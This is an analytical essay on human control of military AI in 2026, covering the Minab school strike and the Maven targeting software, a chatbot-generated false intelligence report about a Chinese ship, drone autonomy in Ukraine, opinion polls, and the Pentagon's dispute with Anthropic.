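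An army could also measure its human control directly by planting known errors in officers' approval queues during exercises and counting how many they catch. If officers approve nine out of ten planted errors, the approval step barely works, regardless of the army's official policy. The test would also give officers a reason to keep looking, because there would be errors to find even if the machine rarely made any.

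## How do failures of immature AI change what militaries accept?

So far, the American military has responded to failures of its AI by repairing it, not by giving it up. In February 2026, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Within weeks, the Pentagon gave long-term status to Maven, the targeting software it was using in the war, and the company that makes Maven later changed how it checks intelligence. People had approved the strike, and that spring people also acted on a false, AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship. Requiring one more person's approval probably would not have prevented either failure.

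### What makes a system immature

A military AI system is immature when nobody yet knows how well it will work in war. It may have had little testing in combat conditions, or its data may be old or come from places very different from the battlefield. It may produce false answers that appear certain, or its users may not know which tasks it can't do. Some of these weaknesses are much easier to see in advance than others.

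A commander can ask for the test record. If an image classifier has only been tested on trucks in the Nevada desert, its test report should make that clear, and a commander about to fight in a forest can see that it hasn't been tested for those conditions. West Point cadets similarly gave less weight to an AI adviser that was still in testing. Even an accurate record can go out of date once the enemy adapts.

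An entry in a target database can carry the date somebody last checked it, so a commander can in principle see how old the data are. But targeting software merges satellite images, radar tracks and written reports into one picture, and unless the designers chose to show the dates, a ten-year-old entry looks the same as one from this morning. Data from the wrong places are harder to detect, because the commander has to notice what is missing.

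A language model can describe an invented cargo as fluently as a real one, and the only reliable way to catch the error is to check the original documents. A commander can check a system's tests and dates before using it, but will probably discover false output and any still unknown limits through exercises or failures.

### The school in Minab

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on the morning of February 28, the first day of the war. About an hour later, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession while 170 to 264 pupils were there, most of them aged 7 to 12. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while in late November *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported 156, including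 120 children.

The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on the military's preliminary inquiry, which found the United States responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied older intelligence that still showed the building as part of the base. According to the Times' analysis of geospatial data, a fence had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, so part of the targeting data was roughly a decade out of date.

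The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an intelligence analyst who spotted changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

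Maven's part is much less clear. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. The school's coordinates therefore probably passed through Maven, but this doesn't show that an algorithm picked them. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Forecast International thinks an early account of Claude's role was inaccurate.

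Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, and the base in Minab was a fixed site that the military already knew about. Military Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who thought the missile had almost certainly just flown to the coordinates it was given. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge, and his company builds semi-autonomous drones. Other reports, summarised by O'Connor, blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that people blame AI even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. The Pentagon could settle much of this, but it had not released its findings by November 26. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined in March to comment on AI's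 role.

From what is known, the failure lay mainly in outdated data and with the people who should have updated it. Maven's design may also have contributed. If Maven presented the building as a valid target without showing the age of the entry, that was a design flaw, and it could have affected many other targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, warns that design flaws can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

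More human control at the moment of approval would probably not have saved the school. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. An extra officer looking at the same file would have seen the same military building. But a person whose job was to compare the file with recent satellite images would have had a good chance of noticing the fence. At half an hour each, checking the first day's roughly 1,000 targets would have taken about 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 analysts. They could have checked buildings and other fixed targets before the war began.

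### The changes to Maven

The main known change to Maven came from its maker, Palantir. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir responded to the strike with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

This repair is sensible because it targets the likely cause. How much it helps depends on what information the second review can use. If Maven only rereads the database, it will find the same outdated entry and pass it again. To catch the error, it would have to read the analyst's note in another system or compare the entry with new images, and it is unclear whether the upgrades allow either. The upgrades also assign the extra check to the software. As far as is known, then, the American response to Minab was to automate more of the checking, which is not what most people mean when they ask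 for human control.

### The report about a Chinese ship

The other failure came to light on September 18, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It had happened in the spring, during the war. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a full account of CNN's findings:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot.
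2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

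Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said planes were already in the air, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have answered with only a protest.

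CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating notes that it is also unclear how the error came to light. Officials may always trace such a report to its sources before an operation, in which case the human check worked, though alarmingly late. But if the error was found only because one official happened to be curious that day, there was hardly a check at all.

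The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the underlying information, did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the three has since confirmed or denied the account.

In this case the chatbot failed by drawing a false conclusion from its sources. But the analyst passed that conclusion on, apparently without checking it, and the organisation made this easy. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's finding that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon's own principles call for staff to use appropriate judgment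 and for AI to be traceable, but the report's standard template hid its origin, which made it hard to trace.

Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, which seems right for the analyst but not for the officers who prepared the boarding. They apparently learned only at the end that AI had helped produce the report. Until then they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work, so they had no reason to apply any suspicion of chatbots they may have had.

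Human control did stop the operation, though it did not stop the strike on Minab. But people had been in charge at every step, and another approver at the top would only have read the same polished document. It would have been better to have a second analyst check the chatbot's answer against the manifest, or to label each claim from a chatbot so readers knew which ones to doubt.

### Rejecting, restricting and repairing

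A military that loses confidence in a system can reject it, restrict it to tasks where mistakes do less harm, or repair it while continuing to use it. The evidence is strongest for repair, since Palantir upgraded Maven during a war that was still going on in late November.

The Pentagon has shown hardly any sign of rejecting Maven. In March, the month after the strike on the school, it made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. Hudson complains that after grave harm to civilians, no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Without such a rule, a pause would depend on a commander deciding to stop using Maven in the middle of a campaign built around it.

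Special Operations Command does not seem to have turned against AI either. In August, after the scare over the ship but before the public knew of it, the command's leader, Admiral Frank Bradley, said that faster intelligence work with AI was enabling missions that would have been impossible years ago. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Bradley also warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were eroding leaders' confidence in digital information. One of the command's own analysts had also eroded some of that confidence, with no enemy involved.

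The benefits that Bradley described help explain why officials would rather fix these tools than drop them. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, but an intelligence chief who remembers it will be reluctant to give up such a tool. The explanation for a failure also matters, because if officials blame humans and old data for the deaths in Minab, they have no reason to reject the AI.

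Militaries do restrict some uses of AI, but the restrictions don't look like responses to these failures. According to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026), the US Air Force is experimenting with AI that prepares the paperwork for promotions and awards, while people still choose who gets them. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* recommends a similar division of labour throughout the service, with machines taking over onerous, low-complexity tasks. The clearest case of restriction after a failure is still the Patriot standby order of 2003, which did not prevent a second shootdown.

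It is also hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. In the case of the Chinese ship, putting findings into a standard format seems to have made a false claim look official. Yet formatting is among the simplest and most tedious tasks in intelligence work, so it would be an obvious one to give to a machine. A promotion board that receives neat, AI-prepared packages could be misled in a similar way, though with much less at stake.

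### The hearing and the airmen

Congress took up the problem at a hearing on September 16, two days before CNN's story appeared. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This contradicts the usual official reassurance that a human always makes the final decision. The Minab case supports the witnesses' point, because by Cooper's account a human did make that decision. It also suggests that the Senate committee's plan to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would achieve little unless somebody specifies what the human has to check. It is unclear whether the hearing has led to any limits on the military's use of Maven.

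Meanwhile, the Air Force has been trying to increase its members' trust in AI. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), published on September 20, reports that the service's future plans depend on this trust, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) will require new doctrine, training and permissions. In May, Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force Wolfe, the service's most senior enlisted member, had already announced training to give every airman a baseline of "AI literacy" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force to Train Every Airman on AI*). MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, argued before the war that leadership, culture and risk management must help to build trust because AI is becoming more powerful but less explainable.

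Chapa's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Pilots trust aircraft they couldn't explain in detail because somebody tests the aircraft and investigates every crash. But leadership and culture can raise trust in a bad system just as well as in a good one, as they did with Patriot. Basic training could even do harm at first, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge of AI makes people defer to it more. The Air Force could reduce that risk by including cases like the Chinese ship in the course and having airmen look for the error.

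The new permissions could matter more than the training. An agent that is allowed to read a database but not to circulate a report can't repeat the analyst's mistake by itself. But if "permissions" mainly means clearing airmen to use agents for more things, the new permissions would make a repeat more likely.

The surveys of troops and officers described in earlier sections all predate the war, so they don't show what airmen and soldiers think now. In Lushenko's 2023 experiment with officers, civilian deaths lowered trust in a system far more than any other factor, which suggests that Minab should have hurt trust in Maven. But that depends on whether troops believe Maven was responsible. The officers in the experiment read how many civilians each system had killed, whereas troops today have heard former officials say that people were at fault. Troops may also have used Maven for months without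 trouble and give that experience more weight than the news.

### The same mistakes without AI

Defenders of military AI can reply that people made such errors long before chatbots existed. O'Connor recalls the Vincennes shootdown, which involved little if any AI, but there are closer parallels. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because intelligence staff had relied on outdated maps and databases. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly claimed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship, and inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. In September 2016, the year before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly troops.

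These cases are good evidence that this sort of error would still happen without AI, but they don't show that AI has no effect on the danger. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who co-wrote the study of air controllers, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never question where their data came from. With AI, Schneider added, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see what it is based on.

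The number of strikes also matters. Suppose an army's human targeters make 1,000 strikes in a month and get 1 in 100 wrong, which is 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows the army to make 5,000 strikes, it will make 25 mistakes. The army could then truthfully say that AI had made each strike safer, even though more people died by mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the extra strikes shorten the war.

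There is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI reduced harm, and civilian harm rose after AI was introduced. The software may not have caused the rise, because the number and kind of strikes may have changed at the same time, but the finding puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI protects civilians.

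Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis also said that militaries seldom ask for AI features that would protect civilians, so developers don't supply them. One such feature, which should be among the cheaper ones to build, would warn when a target's entry is ten years old.

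## When do competition and speed override the wish for human control?

Many Americans who oppose building autonomous weapons change their answer if another country builds them first, but pollsters have hardly tested whether this also makes people willing to let a machine fire without human approval. Armed forces have two practical reasons to allow machines to fire without approval. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and an enemy with automated weapons may attack faster than people can respond. In 2026 the Pentagon moved quickly towards more autonomy, mostly without saying what would happen to human approval.

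### Jamming in Ukraine

Most drones need a continuous link to a human operator, who uses it to fly the drone, find the target and fire. According to CSIS, jamming, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can cut this link, and most drones then drift off course or crash. An army can speed up slow approvals by adding staff, but nobody can approve anything once the link is cut. The army's only options then seem to be a weapon that can find its target and fire without an operator, or no weapon.

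Ukraine is the best place to examine this argument, because drones carry out about 80 percent of both sides' strike missions there. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. But as of mid-2026 no army had fielded a drone that did everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Russia's V2U had come closest. The same analysis later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". This apparent contradiction may only reflect two standards of autonomy. A drone that can't plan its own mission may still pick a target and attack it without human approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

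A typical strike with a single first-person-view drone, which is flown through its camera, still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. So a human normally makes the decision, even in a war where jamming gives both armies a strong reason to remove the human. This might be because commanders want it that way, or only because the technology can't yet replace them.

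The same figures suggest that the commander's decision is not the main demand on staff. Removing it would free at most one person per strike, while a drone that steered itself would not need a pilot and would still leave the decision to the commander.

Jamming also justifies less autonomy than it seems to, because an operator can choose a target while the link works and let the drone steer itself the rest of the way. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. In both cases a person still picks the target, although nobody can call off the self-steering drone after the link is lost, even if a school bus pulls up beside the target. The argument for autonomy is strongest when a drone has to search for its target far behind the front, beyond any link or cable, because requiring human approval there would mean giving up the mission.

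### When people are too slow

Even with a perfect communications link, human operators may be too slow. Suppose 200 attack drones reach a base within two minutes, and ten operators each need ten seconds to approve a shot. They can approve 120 shots in that time, so at least 80 drones get through. The base could add operators, but the attacker can probably add cheap drones faster. The sensible solution is for a person to switch the defences to automatic and stay ready to stop the firing.

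That example favours automation, because almost everything flying at the base is hostile and few civilians are in the way. The school in Minab was nearly the opposite case. It was a fixed building, and the attacker usually sets the only deadline for striking one.

CSIS also argues that because Russia gains experience from every engagement, "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" for the United States. But it proposes experimenting in American training and exercises, which wouldn't require anyone to give up approval in combat.

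### If other countries build them first

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, while 39 percent supported it. When Gallup asked people to consider other nations developing the weapons first, opposition fell by about a third, to 32 percent, and support rose to 53 percent. The share who strongly supported the weapons roughly doubled, to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons*.

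Gallup ran the poll "in partnership with" the Special Competitive Studies Project and does not say who paid for it, though partners in such polls usually contribute money. The project, a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to win its technological competition with China, so it had an interest in this result. But Brookings, a Washington think tank, had already found a similar effect in a 2018 online poll of 2,000 people. Support for developing AI for warfare rose to 45 percent, with 25 percent opposed, if adversaries were already developing it.

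Gallup's second question gave people a reason to build the weapons and no reason not to, and the ITIF poll suggests that one-sided arguments can change answers a lot. But the reason is realistic. Other countries are working on such weapons, and 87 percent of Gallup's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades. Many of them must have known about rivals when they answered the first question, so the second may mostly have reminded them of the competition, as a government that wanted the weapons would also do.

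*AI on the Battlefield?* used a survey of 2,500 people in the United States to examine whether outside threats drive this support. People were more likely to support lethal AI weapons if they liked AI in general, held militaristic views, favoured American dominance or saw other countries as competitors. (In the nine-country survey, people who saw AI as risky were also slightly more supportive.) In an experiment in the US study, telling people that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons raised support.

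The study concludes that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons. That explanation doesn't fit the result for allies very well, since a British autonomous drone is no threat to Americans. Perhaps the weapons seem more normal, or inevitable, once other countries have them. If so, news about rivals could reduce opposition partly for the same reason.

Competition from other countries did not change people's support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This makes sense if many people would most like nobody to have the weapons, but would rather both sides had them than only the rival. They would then agree to build the weapons when a rival does, but still want a treaty. Such a treaty would be hard to verify, because two drones that look identical might differ only in whether their software waits for approval.

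Neither survey shows that people would give up human approval, because Americans can want their country to have the weapons and also want a human to decide when to use them. In the ITIF poll, at least half the sample must have held both views.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public fight over human control in 2026 was about whether a supplier could insist on it. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, gives the sequence:

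- In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27.
- Anthropic refused on February 26, two days before the war with Iran began.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
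- On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by September 2.

In a public statement on February 26, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day matter for national defence. Anthropic was therefore objecting to the models' unreliability, not to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because, he said, it conflicts with democratic values, which better models wouldn't change.

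The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its best argument is that a supplier who can forbid a use in peacetime might also forbid it during a war. The White House's June memorandum turned this concern into a general rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Observers largely regard the rule on contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

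The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's contract would have kept its limit in place regardless of the directive. In the poll that Rocco reported, the Americans who wanted human judgment over lethal force were not asked whether a company or the government should protect it.

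Courts have ruled differently on the two legal grounds the government used. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering seeking further review. As of early December 2026 the exclusion appears to stand, and it is unclear whether the company has done so.

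The appeals court was applying a law on the security of government purchases, so its ruling doesn't settle whether a human must approve killing. Anthropic's refusal couldn't have settled it either, because the Pentagon had also awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025 and could turn to them instead.

### What the new policies leave of human approval

Hegseth's order on contracts was part of a larger push. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory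 requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

As these accounts describe it, the strategy does not abolish human approval. But the directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a departmental policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. It is unclear whether the board has done so. The Senate committee's plan to write the phrase into law is more valuable than the phrase's vagueness suggests, because the board couldn't waive a statute.

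The strategy also directs the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates". An officer who stops to question a target lengthens the cycle, but the mistake the officer prevents won't appear in either number. Units that want to look good on these measures will have a reason to shorten such checks, even if no one orders them to.

The June memorandum is not much firmer. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Having a human on the loop would meet that standard, and so might fixing the software after a bad strike. The memorandum does hold commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would reduce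 the risks if its rewritten directive shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said Ukraine showed the need for a system that can adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. The command will both buy and use drones, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can improve them together. A November 30 memo says the command's mission, to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems at scale, is now official. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human approval. The memo adds that Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

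An unmanned drone can still have a remote pilot, so the command does not by itself remove anyone from a decision. Pressure to reduce human control is more likely to come from the command's growth. CSIS notes that the Pentagon's existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Hegseth is also creating career paths for "autonomous warfighters". People whose budgets and promotions depend on autonomy will probably argue for more of it.

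### Faster mistakes

Critics reply that removing people also speeds up mistakes. If a faulty system gets 5 percent of its strikes wrong and nobody notices for four hours, it makes 2 mistakes at 10 strikes an hour and 40 at 200 strikes an hour. To keep the number at 2 at the faster rate, somebody would have to notice the fault within 12 minutes, but it usually takes much longer to find out who was in a building.

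This is a good argument against automating strikes where civilians may be present, but it doesn't apply equally everywhere. Delay can kill people too, for instance when a launcher fires on a town while an officer is still checking the target. And human control slows mistakes without preventing many of them if several people pass on the same false information, as with the report about the Chinese ship.

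Scholars disagree more about escalation. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* cites a July 2025 study in which the research organisation RAND judged that AI's net effect "may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability". Keating fears that an error like the one about the ship could start a world war if it happened during a crisis between the United States and China. These views are compatible, because AI could make war less likely overall even if removing people from decisions to fire made it more likely.

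Armies may also keep less human control than would be good for everyone. If one side's commander takes ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, both countries get ten more minutes to discover that the first shot was a mistake. The delay benefits both sides but puts only the slower one at a military disadvantage. Each government therefore has a reason to automate beyond the level it would prefer for both sides. Automated nuclear threats are an extreme case of this problem. A delay on one side also helps much less if the other side's machines keep firing in the meantime.

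### Changing preferences or changing institutions?

There is little sign that the public has stopped wanting human control. Gallup's shift happened between two questions in the same poll, so it reflects a condition people attach to their answer, not a change of opinion over time. Comparing Gallup's 53 percent with the 45 percent Brookings found in 2018 doesn't show a trend either, because the questions and samples were different.

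The institutions have changed much more, but not enough to say that they have overruled the public. The Pentagon has kept its options open through contracts that allow any lawful use, a board that can waive rules and a directive that it must review every year. It has not announced that machines may now kill without approval, though its 2023 directive never required approval for every strike. Most Americans say they want firmer rules. But more than half of those in the ITIF poll had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, so officials probably risk little politically by ignoring that preference.

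A better survey experiment would tell some respondents about a rival's autonomous weapons, then ask all respondents whether to build such weapons and who should approve a strike. If those told about the rival were more likely to support building the weapons but just as likely to want a human to approve strikes, a government could cite the rival to justify buying the weapons, but not to justify letting them choose whom to kill.
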